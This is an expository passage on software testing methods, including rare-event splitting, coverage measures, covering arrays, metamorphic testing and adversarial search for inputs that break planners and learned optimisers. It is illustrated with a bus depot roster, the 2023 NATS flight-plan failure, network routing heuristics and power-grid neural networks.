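When a failure builds up gradually, the tester can use splitting instead. She defines a series of levels that lead towards failure, runs many simulations from the start, and saves the state of each one that reaches the first level. She then runs new simulations from the saved states with fresh random events, saves the states of those that reach the second level, and so on until failure. The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions of simulations that reached each successive level.

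A simulation of the depot might cover a month, with levels based on how many rested drivers remain after the early shifts are filled. Suppose failure is four levels away and one run in ten gets from each level to the next. The probability of failure is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one month in 10,000. With 1,000 runs at each level, the relative error would be about 19%. Plain sampling with 4,000 full months would probably produce no failures. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events via Subset Simulation* (2025) applies a version of splitting to instability in power grids, in which the program sets the levels as it goes so that the same fraction of runs reaches each one.

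López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, used splitting on a simulated wireless network in which work queues up whenever capacity drops. The network failed if the delay stayed above 100 milliseconds for five seconds. The levels were a delay of 10 milliseconds, a delay of 100 milliseconds, and then staying above 100 milliseconds for 2.5 seconds and for the full five. With a budget of five million time steps, plain sampling could complete only about 4,167 runs, so it could not measure probabilities much below 0.00024. López and Azarbahram estimate that splitting could reach about one in 100 million on the same budget. But they aimed for 20 successes at each level, and their approximate formula then implies a relative error of up to about 45%.

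They also replaced the simulator with a neural network that generates the next stretch of delays from the previous one. They trained it on 20,000 runs of the original simulator, and its failure estimates closely followed the original's. This is encouraging for operators who have records but no simulator. But López and Azarbahram could generate as many training runs as they liked and gave near-failures extra weight, whereas a depot's records might contain very few near-failures. The experiment also doesn't test a learned planner, because the learned part was the simulator.

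Splitting depends on failures that develop gradually, and software often fails without a gradual build-up. Littlewood and Strigini noted that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not from too much of some identifiable stress. A shortage of rested drivers builds up over days, so intermediate levels make sense for it. But a planner that subtracts local times will make the same mistake on the night the clocks change, regardless of how many simulations reached the previous level.

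### How often is "unusual"?

All these estimates depend on the tester's figure for how often unusual days naturally occur. If that figure is wrong, the result is wrong in the same proportion. The table uses the same 1,000 runs and 100 failures throughout.

| Assumed frequency of unusual days | Weight of each failure | Estimated daily failure rate | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
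| 1 in 50 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 8 months |
| 1 in 200 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 2.7 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 13.7 years |

More simulation cannot reduce this uncertainty. Ten years of records would contain about 18 unusual days, so the estimated frequency would have a relative error of about 23%. If the unusual days came in spells of five, the records would contain only three or four spells, and the error would be more than 50%. Both errors are much larger than the 10% error from sampling.

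Part of the result does not depend on how often unusual days occur, which weakens the objection. The tester has learned that the planner fails on about 20% of unusual days, give or take four percentage points. A manager will probably want that fixed whether such days come twice a year or once in three years. If she needs a daily rate, the tester can recalculate it for any frequency without running the planner again. A tester who only wants to cover many kinds of day, or to find failures without estimating how common they are, does not need the frequency.

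The simulator's omissions are a more serious problem. The 20% is an average over different kinds of unusual day. If the planner fails whenever extra shifts coincide with sickness and never otherwise, the figure depends on how often the simulator combines the two. Records contain too few such days to show how often it should. A kind of day that nobody thought to include will never appear, and no weight can correct for that. López and Azarbahram concede that operators rarely have a perfect simulator. A tester who simulated each of Comair's days separately, starting the monthly transaction count from zero every morning, could have simulated a million ice storms without reaching the limit.

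## What can coverage-based testing find?

A tester who wants to find faults, but not estimate how often they occur, can start by listing what the tests must exercise, such as lines of code, ranges of inputs, constraints or combinations of inputs. Coverage is the share of this list that the tests have exercised so far. The choice of what to list largely determines which faults the tests can find.

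### Lines of code

*Metamorphic Coverage* (Ba, Jiang and Rigger, 2026) defines the most common kinds of coverage. Line coverage is the percentage of the program's lines that the tests have run. Branch coverage counts the alternative routes through the program, such as the two outcomes of an "if". Both reveal code that no test has run, such as the code for split duties at a depot that seldom uses them.

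But running a faulty line doesn't necessarily expose the fault. At the bus depot, the line that sets the minimum rest runs every time the planner makes a roster. If a programmer typed 8 there instead of 11, one ordinary day would cover the line, and that day's roster would still be legal.

Mutation testing measures whether a test suite would detect such a mistake. The tester makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate error, and counts how many fail at least one test. Ba and colleagues note that compiling and running every copy takes a long time. But a planner may have only a few dozen rules, so the depot could reasonably test one altered copy per rule. A suite of ordinary days would miss a copy that requires only 8 hours of rest.

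### Neurons

Line coverage is of little use for a neural network, which performs much the same multiplications for every input. In 2017 Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of the network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. They argued that inputs that activate previously inactive units may expose behaviour that earlier tests missed. Their tool, DeepXplore, found thousands of wrong outputs in networks for driving, image recognition and other tasks.

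Those results didn't establish that the errors were found because of the coverage. In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues reported that increasing neuron coverage made the test inputs less natural and exposed fewer defects. One weakness of neuron coverage is that it counts each unit separately. A learned planner at the depot might activate all its units during a month of ordinary days without ever receiving eight early shifts and two absences together.

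Neuron coverage is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of whether a test suite is good enough. Ba and colleagues reviewed ten well-known testing methods published between 2014 and 2024. Two were for AI systems, and their developers had judged each method by the bugs it found and the time it took. Ten methods are a small sample, but operators seem to have little reason to set a target for neuron coverage when nobody has shown that reaching it makes a planner safer.

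### Constraints at their limits

Input coverage divides each input into ranges and requires a test from every range. The tester assumes that the program treats all values within a range alike. Suppose a driver needs at least 11 hours of rest before a shift that starts at 07:00. The finish time of the previous shift then has two ranges, up to 20:00 and after 20:00. Tests with finishes at 15:00 and 02:00 would cover both ranges, but they would not reveal that a programmer had typed 8 instead of 11, because 16 hours of rest is enough under either minimum and five hours is too little under either.

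Tests at the limit are far more likely to catch errors. For example, if drivers need 11 hours of rest before a shift that starts at 07:00, the system should accept a driver who finished at 20:00 but not one who finished at 20:01. Constraint coverage requires, for every hard constraint, at least one test with zero slack, meaning that the schedule only just satisfies the constraint.

A test exercises a rule only if the rule has zero slack and breaking it would improve the roster, as it would when rested drivers are scarce. A tester can check the second condition by deleting the rule and running the test again. If the roster doesn't change, the test hasn't exercised the rule.

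### Nine tests for the depot

Suppose the tester varies four conditions, each at three levels. There are four, six or eight early shifts. None, one or two of the six rested drivers are sick. One of the healthy ones worked a split duty the day before, which was due to end at 19:00 and ended 0, 60 or 61 minutes late. The night falls in midweek, between two weekly rosters, or between two weekly rosters at the end of a month. The other six drivers finished at 23:00 as usual. The depot would rather leave a shift uncovered than give it to a tired driver, so the tester can work out how many shifts the planner should leave uncovered.

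| Test | Early shifts | Off sick | Delay | Night | Uncovered shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | None | Midweek | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 60 min | Month end | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 61 min | Week end | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 60 min | Week end | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 61 min | Midweek | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | None | Month end | 2 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 61 min | Month end | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | None | Week end | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 60 min | Midweek | 4 |

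The four conditions have 81 possible combinations, but these nine tests include every pair of levels. For example, eight shifts appear once with each number of absences, each delay and each kind of night. A table with this property is called a covering array.

The tests would catch several mistakes that don't show up on ordinary days. If someone had entered the minimum rest as 8 hours instead of 11, the planner would treat the drivers who finished at 23:00 as rested. In six of the nine tests, it would then fill shifts that it should leave uncovered. If the planner did not use Sunday's finishing times when it made Monday's roster, tests 3, 6, 7 and 8 could reveal it. If it rounded rest to the nearest hour, it would accept the driver with 10 hours and 59 minutes in tests 3, 5 and 7. Test 4 would catch a planner that required more than 11 hours, because covering every shift takes all six rested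 drivers, including the one with exactly 11 hours. A depot with a second rest rule, such as a minimum weekly break, would need similar tests on both sides of that limit.

NIST, the US standards institute, has described how to measure which combinations an existing test suite covers. The depot's four conditions have 54 pairs of levels. A year in which every day had six shifts, no sickness and no delay would cover only 12 of these pairs, even if it included all three kinds of night.

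The nine tests cover 36 of the 108 possible triples. If the planner failed only with eight shifts, two absences and a month end, the tests would miss the failure, because the only one with eight shifts and two absences falls in midweek. The depot's problem is small enough to avoid this risk by testing all 81 combinations, which would take about four hours even if each run took 177 seconds, as in Suita.

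### From four conditions to ten

Ten conditions at three levels each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Testing all of them at 177 seconds each would take about four months. But there are only 405 pairs of levels from different conditions, and each test contains 45 of them.

The depot's table can be extended to cover all ten new conditions. Its four condition columns are numbered 1 to 4, and each new condition gets a different two-digit code made from those numbers, such as 11, 12 or 13. In a first batch of nine tests, each condition takes its levels from the column that matches its first digit. In a second batch of nine, it uses the column that matches its second digit. Any two conditions differ in at least one digit, so at least one of the batches contains all nine pairs of their levels. Both batches start with the same test, in which every condition is at its first level, so 17 tests are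 enough and would take about 50 minutes.

Seventeen random tests would do worse, missing about 55 of the 405 pairs on average, because each test would have a one-in-nine chance of containing any given pair.

Covering triples of conditions takes more tests than covering pairs. An array in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* covers every triple of ten two-level conditions in 13 tests, compared with 1,024 for all combinations. For larger cases, *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives a rule of thumb. If each condition has v levels, covering every combination of any n conditions takes at least vⁿ tests, and a real suite may need two or three times as many. For ten three-level conditions, that means roughly 54 to 81 tests for all triples and 1,500 to 2,200 for all combinations of six. The smallest possible number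 is generally unknown, and published arrays can be larger than necessary. NIST prints a nine-test array for a case in which eight tests are enough.

### How many conditions does a failure need?

Covering pairs or triples makes sense only if most failures depend on so few conditions. When Kuhn and colleagues compared reports from several kinds of software, the largest proportion of failures that depended on few conditions came from medical devices that manufacturers had recalled over 15 years. Of the 109 recalls with enough detail, tests of all pairs could have found 97% of the flaws. Only three flaws needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes one medical device that failed when the altitude adjustment was zero and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute.

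In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues also analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and concluded that no failure they reviewed involved more than four to six conditions. NIST's *Our Research Program* now puts the maximum at six across thousands of failure reports.

One of the earlier experiments tested the planning software in the Remote Agent, a program that planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Tests of all pairs of inputs found more than 80% of the bugs that made the software produce a wrong plan or no plan, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

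These figures probably understate how common complicated faults are. A fault has to cause a failure before anyone can report it, and one that needs six unusual conditions at once may stay hidden for the life of the program. About two-thirds of the medical recalls also lacked the detail needed for the analysis, and the faults behind them may have been more complicated. Kuhn and colleagues add that the method may work less well for software whose failures depend on the order of events. This is a limitation for rosters, because a driver's remaining monthly hours depend on all earlier shifts.

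### The flight plan that needed six conditions

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped a program at NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the United Kingdom. The program, FPRSA-R, took flight plans that airlines had already made and extracted the part of each route that crossed British airspace, but did not optimise the routes.

The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the European agency Eurocontrol had added waypoints to the airline's route, as it normally does. FPRSA-R found where the flight entered British airspace and then looked for the exit point. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained a DVL, but it stood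 for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. FPRSA-R accepted the match, which put the flight's exit from British airspace well before its entry.

The program then shut itself down to avoid sending false data to controllers. A backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan and also shut down. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 700 to 800 in busy periods. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

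NATS lists six conditions for the failure and reports that the program would have handled the plan normally if any one of them had been absent. The route had to contain two waypoints with the same code. Both had to lie outside British airspace, one on each side, and one had to be near the exit. The airline's plan had to include the duplicate before British airspace, omit the duplicate after it, and omit the true exit point. Tests that cover every pair of these conditions might easily miss the failure. But six yes-or-no conditions have only 64 combinations, so a tester who had thought of all six could have tried every combination.

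There is disagreement about whether anyone should have thought of them. NATS argues that the combination was extremely hard to predict and that nobody can test every scenario in a complex system. Its testers had used many past and simulated flight plans. But NATS's own design guide described how to handle duplicate codes, and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, accidentally left that step out of the program. The Civil Aviation Authority's review panel would have expected the manufacturer to test the step and NATS to confirm that it worked.

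The panel's argument is stronger because the specification already included the case. But a careless test of that step could still have passed, because most routes with duplicate codes caused no trouble. The tester would have needed a route on which leaving out the step changed the result. The depot's rest rule needs the same kind of test.

### When nobody knows the right answer

The depot's nine tests are easy to check because simple arithmetic gives the number of uncovered shifts. For 14 people over 245 days, a program can check whether a roster follows the rules, but that check doesn't show whether the planner was right to report that no legal roster exists, or whether a better one was available. This is the test oracle problem, in which the tester can produce any number of difficult inputs but has no independent way to know the correct outputs.

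Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by comparing outputs with each other. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gives an example from databases. Every row of a table has a value above five, has a value that is not above five, or has no value. Searches for these three kinds of row must therefore return the whole table between them. If they don't, the tester can tell that the database has a bug without knowing what the table contains.

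For the depot, the tester could try changes like these:

| Change to the input | Required effect |
|---|---|
| Give the drivers different names | The same number of uncovered shifts, and no change in legality |
| List the shifts in a different order | The same |
| Add a rested driver | No more uncovered shifts than before |
| Add one early shift | At most one more uncovered shift |
| Add a separate depot with its own staff and buses | No change in the first depot's uncovered shifts |

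These effects must hold for a planner that always finds the best roster. With a heuristic planner, a small difference may only mean that the search followed a different path. The tester should compare the number of uncovered shifts rather than who is assigned to each shift, because several rosters may be equally good.

Some changes to a test input are much better than others at exposing a given fault. Ba and colleagues give the example of a short program meant to calculate the difference between two numbers. It subtracts correctly if the first number is larger, but otherwise its answer is one too large, so it gives 1 for (3, 2) and 2 for (2, 3). Swapping the numbers exposes the error, but adding ten to both doesn't, because the answer is still one too large. Tests of either kind can run every line, so they get the same line coverage score.

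Metamorphic coverage, a proposed measure, counts only the lines of code that one input in a test pair runs and the other doesn't. In a study of databases, compilers and constraint solvers, those lines overlapped with the fixes for 50 of 64 known bugs. When used to guide the choice of database tests, the measure helped find 41% more bugs than ordinary code coverage did.

Most of the changes in the table would not reveal the wrong rest period at the depot. A planner with a minimum rest of 8 hours entered instead of 11 would apply the same wrong limit to renamed drivers as to the originals. Metamorphic tests detect inconsistency, so the tester still needs cases with known answers at the limit of each rule.

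### Testing learned planners with equivalent problems

Nair, Peng and Ravindran (*Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, 2026) applied metamorphic testing to neural networks that imitate conventional optimisers. Three of the networks, GridSFM, LUMINA and GENCO, predict the cheapest way to run power stations while meeting demand and respecting the grid's limits. The researchers tested them on five grids with 14 to 4,661 connection points (four grids for GENCO), using 13 kinds of change. Some changes only rewrote the data, for instance by renumbering the connection points. Others altered the structure without changing the best solution, for instance by splitting a generator in half.

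A change that looks harmless may create a different problem, so Nair and colleagues solved both versions with a conventional solver and kept the pair only if the results agreed. This check mattered most in a separate test on delivery routes, where they added a city at the midpoint of a road on the best tour. The extra city should make no difference, but it can because the solver rounds distances to whole numbers. With 100 cities, only 578 of 1,000 pairs passed the checks. For the power grids, they also set a threshold to distinguish real differences from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

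GridSFM failed all 13 kinds of test on at least one grid, although one of those failures was marginal. LUMINA failed nine. GENCO appeared to fail all 13, but more precise arithmetic reduced this to eight. When the researchers renumbered the smallest grid, one of GridSFM's predictions of reactive power, which supports the grid's voltage, changed by 30 megavolt-amperes, about 30,000 times the threshold. The smallest grid is outside the range GridSFM's developers intended, but GridSFM also failed the same kind of test on grids within that range.

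Several failures came from specific steps. To describe loops in the grid, GridSFM gave each line a plus or minus sign that depended on how the connection points at its ends were numbered. Renumbering the smallest grid flipped 13 of 25 signs. Using the direction stored in the data instead almost eliminated the discrepancy. LUMINA passed information along each line in only one direction, so swapping the two ends in the data changed its prediction. Untrained copies of the networks, with random weights, failed nearly the same tests, so these faults came from the design, not the training.

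Repairing the inconsistency did not guarantee good predictions. Nair and colleagues could not confirm that any repair kept accuracy and constraint violations within 10% of their original levels on every grid. No GridSFM or LUMINA prediction they tested balanced power to within 10 megawatts and 10 megavolt-amperes at every connection point. A direct constraint check would have rejected them all without any metamorphic test, but the metamorphic tests helped find the cause.

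Their routing results show more clearly what an average can miss. They tested POMO, a routing network from 2020, on finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. Rotating or reflecting the map doesn't change the length of the best tour.

| Cities | Average excess over the shortest tour | Maps on which rotation or reflection changed POMO's tour length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.023% | 12.7% |
| 50 | 0.126% | 50.1% |
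| 100 | 0.348% | 89.5% |

The answer nearly always depends on the map's orientation, but this can't be seen from the average excess of 0.348%, which looks excellent. The practical harm is small, because a slightly longer route doesn't violate any constraints, and on a related delivery problem the typical difference was only 0.35% of the cost.

A failure in DIFUSCO, another neural network, is more worrying for rosters. DIFUSCO looks for the largest set of points in a graph with no two directly connected, much as a scheduler might look for the largest set of duties that don't clash. When the researchers added a second, unconnected graph, DIFUSCO chose a different number of points in 35.6% of tests. The cause was a step that rescaled the scores of all points together, and rescaling each connected part separately eliminated the failures. A roster planner with the same fault could treat one depot's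 drivers differently because another depot was busy.

Conventional heuristics failed some of these tests too. Renumbering changed the result in 84.8% of cases for one that broke ties by number. Nair and colleagues chose their examples to find failures, so the percentages don't indicate how common such faults are in learned planners generally. They didn't test unusual demand or compare the cost or effectiveness of their method with that of ordinary checks. An operator could combine the methods by applying the same changes to each of the depot's nine tests.

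### A condition nobody listed

A tester could run all 59,049 combinations of ten conditions, each with three possible values, and still not learn how an eleventh condition affects the system. Past failures and written specifications can suggest conditions to add, but they include only those that somebody has already noticed.

In June 2024 NATS ran the flight plan that had caused the failure through the original 2018 version of its software. According to an addendum to the Civil Aviation Authority's review, that version also lacked the step for duplicate codes, but it would have passed the plan to staff and kept running because a separate check detected that the route made no sense. Frequentis Comsoft left this check out in 2021, when it rewrote much of the program for a change in the airspace controlled from Prestwick. NATS had cited more than 15 million successfully processed plans as evidence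 that the failure was hard to foresee, but some of those plans had gone through the older version, which still had the check. NATS could not have asked for a test of the missing check because it never knew the check existed.

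## How does adversarial search find the demand that breaks a planner?

The nine tests at the bus depot exposed several faults, but the tester had to choose the levels of each condition herself. Adversarial search leaves that choice to an optimiser, which searches for the demand that makes the planner perform worst. The most detailed experiments are on computer networks and power grids, where researchers can write the planner as a set of equations.

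### One optimisation inside another

Let d be a day's demand, D the set of demands the tester considers realistic, and P(d) the plan that the planner makes for d. If F measures the quality of a plan, the tester can look for the largest gap between the planner and the best possible plan:

maximise F(best plan for d) − F(P(d)), over all d in D

If she is looking for broken rules, she maximises the violation instead:

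maximise v(P(d)), over all d in D

Here v is the amount by which a plan breaks a hard constraint, such as the missing hours of rest.

Many planners are optimisers, so the tester's optimisation contains another one, which makes it a bilevel problem. The outer level chooses the demand, and the inner level computes the planner's response. Standard solvers accept only one level, so the inner one has to be rewritten as ordinary constraints.

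### Demand pinning on five nodes

*Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaOpt, a program that does this rewriting automatically. One of the paper's test cases is demand pinning, a heuristic Microsoft uses to route traffic between its sites. Demand pinning sends every demand at or below a threshold down its shortest path, then routes the larger demands optimally through the remaining capacity. This saves time because the optimiser has fewer demands to route.

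The smallest example has five nodes and a threshold of 50 units. The links from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 each carry up to 100 units. A detour from 1 to 3 through nodes 4 and 5 carries up to 50.

| Traffic | Units wanted | Demand pinning carries | Best routing carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 50 | 50, through node 2 | 50, by the detour |
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 to 3 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 250 | 150 | 250 |

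Demand pinning loses 100 units, or 40% of the traffic. If the demand from 1 to 3 is d units and the other two demands stay at 100, pinning carries 200 − d units in total and the best routing carries 200 + d, so the gap is 2d up to the threshold. At 51 units, pinning no longer applies, the optimiser uses the detour, and the gap disappears.

Random tests would rarely come close to the worst case. If the tester drew each of the three demands uniformly at random between 0 and 100, the average gap would be about four units, and only one draw in 12,000 would give a gap above 90.

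### How the inner problem becomes a set of constraints

To find such a demand automatically, the solver needs constraints that describe what demand pinning would do. The heuristic's own constraints are not enough, because they only require a plan to carry the pinned 50 units and respect the capacity of each link. A plan that carried only those 50 units would satisfy them, so a solver maximising the gap would choose it and return a gap of 200 units, twice the true figure.

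MetaOpt therefore adds a condition that only an optimal response can satisfy. Take the traffic from 1 to 2 in the example. Pinning leaves room for 100 − d units, customers want x units, and the planner carries a. Now give the capacity a price p and the demand a price q, neither of them negative, with p + q at least 1. For any such prices,

a ≤ p × (100 − d) + q × x

because a cannot exceed either the room or the demand. The two sides can be equal only if a is as large as possible, so the extra condition is that they must be equal. With d = 50 and x = 100, prices of p = 1 and q = 0 make the right-hand side 50, and the planner can carry 50. A plan with a = 0 fails, because no permitted prices make the right-hand side zero.

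The best routing needs no such condition, since maximising the gap already pushes its total as high as possible.

The new equation multiplies a dual variable by a demand, and the solver has to choose both, which makes the problem much slower to solve. MetaOpt avoids this by allowing each demand only a few values, which for demand pinning are zero, the threshold and the maximum. Yes-or-no variables select one of the values, so linear constraints can replace the multiplication. On B4, a network with 12 nodes, restricting the demands this way changed the gap by only 4%. For large networks, MetaOpt also divides the nodes into clusters and searches within each cluster, then between pairs of clusters.

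The price condition works only for convex problems, which rules out rosters like Suita's. MetaOpt can also handle some step-by-step heuristics, provided their constraints allow exactly one plan for each demand. If the planner always broke ties in the same order, a tester could write the depot's practice of picking whoever has been off longest as constraints of this kind.

### The gaps MetaOpt found

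Namyar and colleagues searched for bad demands on five networks. They also tested POP, a heuristic that divides the demands into random groups and gives each group an equal share of every link.

| Network | Nodes | Links | Gap, demand pinning | Gap, POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogentco | 197 | 486 | 33.9% | 20.8% |
| Uninett2010 | 74 | 202 | 28.4% | 20.2% |
| B4 | 12 | 38 | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Abilene | 10 | 26 | 12.7% | 17.3% |
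| SWAN | 8 | 24 | 2.3% | 22.1% |

The percentages are shares of the network's total link capacity. The gap in the five-node example is 29% by this measure, although pinning loses 40% of the traffic. The percentages are also lower bounds, since the simplified search may have missed a demand with a larger gap.

Many of the worst demands for pinning were just below the threshold and ran between nodes that were far apart. A pinned demand takes up capacity on every link of its path, so if local traffic could have filled a path of six links, each pinned unit may displace six others. Namyar and colleagues therefore changed the heuristic to pin a demand only if its ends were close together. With a limit of four links and a low threshold, this made the gap 12.5 times smaller.

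### From lost performance to broken rules

All these results measure lost performance. Namyar and colleagues leave the search for inputs that make a heuristic infeasible to future work, but such inputs are easy to construct. Suppose a fault on the five-node network leaves the link from 1 to 2 with a capacity of 80 units, and customers want 50 units from 1 to 2 and 50 from 1 to 3. Pinning assigns all 100 units to that link, even though the detour could take half of them. A tester would find this case by maximising the pinned traffic on a link minus the link's capacity.

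A performance gap can also become a failure when resources are fixed. *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (Karimi, Pirelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that MetaOpt found for "first fit", which puts each item in the first container with room for it. The items fill 1%, 49%, 51% and 51% of a container. First fit puts the first two together and each of the others in its own container, so it uses three containers when two would be enough. An operator with three containers would lose some efficiency, but an operator with only two would get no usable plan from first fit.

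For the bus depot, the tester would maximise the number of drivers who work after less than 11 hours of rest. Suppose again that a programmer typed 8 instead of 11. If there are four to eight early shifts and up to two of the six rested drivers are sick, the worst case is eight shifts and two absences, which leaves four drivers working after eight hours of rest.

If she requires that some legal plan exists, to exclude days that no planner could handle, she could hide the fault. When the depot must cover every shift, a legal plan exists only if there are enough rested drivers, and on those days even the faulty planner picks rested drivers. The search would correctly report no violations, and the wrong number would stay in the program. If the depot may leave shifts uncovered, a legal plan always exists, so the requirement excludes no days and the search finds the four breaches.

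### Regions of bad demand

An operator cannot tell from one bad input which other inputs are bad, or why. XPlain starts from an input that MetaOpt found and looks for a whole region of similar ones. It then compares the gaps for demands inside and outside the region, and keeps the region only if the gaps inside are significantly larger. For the five-node network, we can work out the region by hand: the demand from 1 to 3 is at most 50, and its sum with at least one of the other demands exceeds 100.

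To find the cause, XPlain draws samples from the region and marks on a diagram where the heuristic's decisions differ from those in the best plan. In the pinning example, it highlighted the traffic from 1 to 3, which the heuristic, unlike the best routing, sent by the short path. Each diagram used 3,000 samples and took 20 minutes. An operator could use such a region to decide when to pass a problem to a slower, more reliable method.

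Karimi and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. A region that passes the statistical test may contain harmless demands, and other bad demands may lie outside every region found. Explaining what makes a heuristic fail across many different networks remains an open problem.

### Using bad cases to write better heuristics

In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) gave cases like these to a language model that wrote new heuristics. They built on FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the search keeps the versions that score best on sample problems. Like training on an average loss, this selection can favour a program that does badly on rare inputs.

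Robusta starts from demand pinning. It uses MetaOpt and XPlain to find bad demands and explain them, then has a language model turn the explanations into suggestions for improvement. The model also writes a separate heuristic for each of five regions. In one region, a few large demands competed with many small ones, and the new heuristic reversed the usual order by routing the large demands first.

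The researchers tested Robusta on a network with 20 nodes and 30 links, using OpenAI's o4-mini model. On 1,500 held-out problems, Robusta's largest loss was 0.5% of the original heuristic's, compared with 14% for FunSearch. The new heuristics took no longer to run and did better on average.

However, MetaOpt needs a mathematical description of a heuristic, and the language model could not produce one for the programs it wrote. Karimi and colleagues therefore searched for bad demands only for the original heuristic and used those demands to evaluate all the new programs. The 28-fold improvement shows that the new programs avoid the original heuristic's failures, but they may fail on other demands. The improvement was also much smaller on a network with 196 nodes, where the largest loss fell from 46% to 27%.

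### Exact search through a trained network

The tester of a learned planner has the network's weights but usually no written heuristic to analyse. Finding a constraint violation is simpler in one respect, because the network computes its output by arithmetic, with no inner optimisation to rewrite.

A typical neuron calculates a weighted sum s of its inputs. Its output z is s if s is positive and zero otherwise. If s always lies between −L and U, four constraints and a variable b, which must be 0 or 1, reproduce this exactly:

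z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ U × b, z ≤ s + L × (1 − b)

If s is 4, b cannot be 0, because z would have to be at most 0 and at least 4. So b is 1 and z is 4. If s is −3, b cannot be 1, because z would have to be at most −3 and at least 0, so b and z are both 0. With these constraints for every neuron, an exact solver can search for the demand that produces the largest violation.

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) applied the exact search to networks that predict the cheapest output of each power station. Each network had three layers of 50 neurons, so the search had 150 yes-or-no variables. They let every load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum, generated 100,000 examples for training and testing, and then searched the whole range. The table shows by how many megawatts the networks broke a power station's limits.

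| Connection points in the grid | Average in the test set | Worst of 100,000 examples | Worst found by exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0.7 | 51.9 | 270.6 |
| 57 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 23.7 |
| 118 | 8.2 | 149.4 | 997.8 |
| 162 | 9.1 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 |
| 300 | 15.3 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 |

On the grid with 118 connection points, the worst violation was about 120 times the average and equalled 23.5% of the grid's maximum demand. The largest violation among 100,000 examples was less than a sixth of that size. The search took an average of about five minutes per grid on a laptop. On the 57-point grid, it also showed that no demand in the range could make the network overload a line.

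One shortcut weakens these guarantees. To reduce the number of variables, Venzke and colleagues fixed every neuron that was always on or always off in the examples, which was more than half of the neurons. An untested demand might switch one of those neurons, and the search would then exclude that demand. The violations in the table are still real, but the true maximum could be higher.

Measuring the gap to the best possible plan was much harder because it reintroduces the inner optimisation. That search took about 26 minutes with 118 connection points and did not finish within three hours with 162 or 300.

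### Training against the worst case

The worst demands lay at the edges of the permitted range. When Venzke and colleagues trained neural networks on loads of 60% to 100% but searched only between 68% and 92%, the worst results on three grids fell below 20% of their original size. An operator can therefore reduce the worst case by training the planner on a wider range of demand than it will handle in use.

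Another approach is to change what the network learns. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, added training penalties for breaking limits or, in one version, for departing from the mathematical conditions of an optimal plan. The penalties don't require a solved answer, so the network could train on more demands than they had solved. On the 118-point grid, the best version reduced the worst violation of a power station's limits from 572 to 177 megawatts but raised the average violation from 0.66 to 3.23 megawatts. A tester who compared only averages would therefore have chosen the network with the larger worst violation.

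Both studies used a simplified model of the grid in which voltages are constant. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) used the full alternating-current equations on grids of 57 to 793 connection points. An exact search for the worst violation would be too slow to repeat during training, so they calculated an upper bound on it and trained the network to lower that bound.

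For example, suppose two loads, x and y, each lie between 0.6 and 1. One neuron outputs x − y when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for y − x. Each output can reach 0.4, so the simplest ceiling on their sum is 0.8. But only one output can be positive at a time, so the true maximum is 0.4. CROWN, the method that Giraud and colleagues used in training, bounds each neuron's output with linear functions of x and y. It gives exactly 0.4 here, but in large networks its ceiling can be far too high.

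They report that their training cut worst-case violations by one to two orders of magnitude. The table shows the results for a network that predicts voltages across the largest grid, in multiples of a reference value. Normal voltage is about 1.

| Limit broken | Worst of 5,000 tests, before and after | Ceiling over all demands, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.01, 0.05 | 53.0, 0.35 |
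| Real power from a station | 0.75, 0.76 | 3,820, 4.66 |
| Reactive power from a station | 0.39, 0.54 | 3,559, 6.72 |

The ceilings fell sharply, but the worst violations found in the tests did not. The true worst case lies between the two. For voltage, that range was 0.01 to 53.0 before the change and 0.05 to 0.35 after it, so we can't tell whether the true worst case improved. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that loose calculations and time limits inflated some of the original ceilings, so much of the drop in the ceilings may come from making the network easier to check.

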